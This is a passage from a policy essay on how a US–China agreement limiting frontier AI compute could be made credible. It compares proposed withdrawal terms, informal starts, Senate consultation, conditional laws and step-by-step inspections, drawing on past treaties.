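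Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. A country could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but would first have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. If there were credible evidence after it left that it was working towards superintelligence, the remaining members could take "protective actions", including military strikes on its AI hardware.

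These terms would, by design, make leaving very damaging for the United States, but they have two weaknesses. First, a president who believed that national survival required leaving would be very unlikely to disable the country's best computers beforehand, and nobody could safely force him to. Second, senators would notice that approving the terms meant accepting in writing that China might attack American data centres.

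Scher and colleagues also mention mutual kill switches, which would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. This is closer to the thinking of Schelling, who noted that ancient rulers exchanged hostages because they couldn't take each other to court. A kill switch would work whatever Congress or the next president decided, so it could make an American promise much more believable. But it would also give Beijing control over some of the most valuable equipment in the United States. Engineers would first have to build a switch that neither side could disable or misuse.

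The other paper makes leaving much easier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the NATO countries agree to cap the computing power used in training, and asks how the cap should end. He examined earlier treaties on weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that they mainly set out how a single country can leave, and that none gives specific conditions for ending the whole agreement.

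Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
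| Grounds for leaving early | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duty on leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters | None proposed |

Finke bases the four months on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members need to be free to respond within the same time. If every country able to build frontier AI had joined, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

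A president who took office on 20 January and gave notice that day could withdraw the United States from Finke's agreement by late May. That might alarm Beijing, but it would probably reassure Congress. The five-year term would also make the agreement easier to sell in Washington, as it did for the freeze on missile launchers in 1972. But every term would include at least one presidential election, and a hostile president could end the agreement just by refusing to renew it.

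The harder an agreement is to leave, the more Beijing can rely on it and the less likely Congress is to approve it. A better clause in either paper would not remove this trade-off. An easy exit works best if China's duties end when the United States leaves, so that China never has to restrain itself alone for long.

### Starting informally and seeking a law later

The two governments could start with what a president can do without Congress, then ask Congress for more once the arrangement had proved useful. World trade rules developed in roughly this way. In 1948 Harry Truman's administration signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but Congress showed so little interest that Truman gave up on it in 1950. Meanwhile the United States had joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade by executive agreement. Congress repeatedly stated that it was neither approving nor disapproving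 the agreement, which still governed much of world trade for over forty years. In 1994 Congress passed the law that brought the United States into the agreement's successor, the World Trade Organization.

The comparison is encouraging, but it makes the prospects for an AI agency look better than they are. The informal trade system could be effective from the start because Congress had already given presidents the power to cut tariffs by agreement. No law gives a president similar power over AI companies.

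Scher and colleagues sketch a similar path for AI, which they call hypothetical rather than a recommendation. It would begin with a declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The next steps would be secure channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps.

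A president could make the declaration and open the channels alone, but he would start to need Congress when he promised notice of companies' training runs. Well before anyone proposed a cap, he would have to ask Congress for a reporting law, which many members might want anyway.

Timing is a problem. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and to produce a loose set of channels rather than a single treaty, so a bill could reach Congress in the middle of the 2028 presidential campaign. Bessent has left room for the talks to expand, saying that the need to manage new risks will grow as the technology advances (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), but he may have only two years left in the job.

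### Bringing senators into the talks

Presidents can also reduce the risk of rejection by involving senators before the text is final. Woodrow Wilson took no senators to Paris in 1919, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Franklin Roosevelt chose two senators, one from each party, for the American delegation that negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, and the Senate approved it 89–2. In 1985 Senate leaders set up a bipartisan group to observe the arms talks with the Soviet Union, and its members met negotiators from both sides in Geneva. The Senate approved the treaty on medium-range missiles by a wide margin in 1988.

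These examples don't prove that consultation won the votes. The UN Charter was very popular, and Reagan's treaty would probably have passed anyway. But consultation takes little effort, and it would also help Beijing, because Chinese negotiators could find out which terms would fail in the Senate before giving something up to get them.

An AI observer group would need to include Republicans who distrust China, since theirs are the votes in doubt. Some might use what they learned to attack the talks, but it would be better to hear their objections while the two governments could still change the text.

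### Duties that start when the other side performs

Washington could make its own obligations depend on China's. Congress might pass a law capping the largest training runs, to take effect only when the president finds that China has an equivalent cap in force and that inspectors have verified it. The American cap would end if the Chinese one did.

Congress has long written laws like this. An 1890 tariff law required the president to impose duties on sugar, coffee and certain other goods from any country whose tariffs he found unfair to the United States. Importers argued that Congress had given the president its power to make laws, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Field v. Clark* (1892).

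A conditional law would address the complaint that an agreement would restrain only Americans, because it would not take effect until China acted. It would also give Beijing an unusual kind of American commitment, one that Congress had approved before China did its part.

The weak point is that a president who disliked the agreement could refuse to make the finding, much as Trump refused to certify the Iran nuclear deal in 2017. Congress could reduce this risk by providing that the cap, once started, would continue unless the president reported a specific Chinese violation, with evidence, to both houses. A president could still make a false report, but would have to defend it.

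The two governments could also divide the bargain into small steps. Schelling recommended this for parties who don't trust each other, because neither risks much at any one step and both have a reason to behave well to reach the next. Each country might admit inspectors to one data centre, then to five, then to all the large ones. This keeps L in the calculation above small at every stage, so Beijing would need much less confidence in the next president.

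Some parts of an agreement are hard to carry out in small steps. A cap on training would have little effect until each side had located most of the other's chips, and either side could leave its most important site until last. Small steps also take time, and AI models may improve a great deal between the first data centre covered and the fifth.
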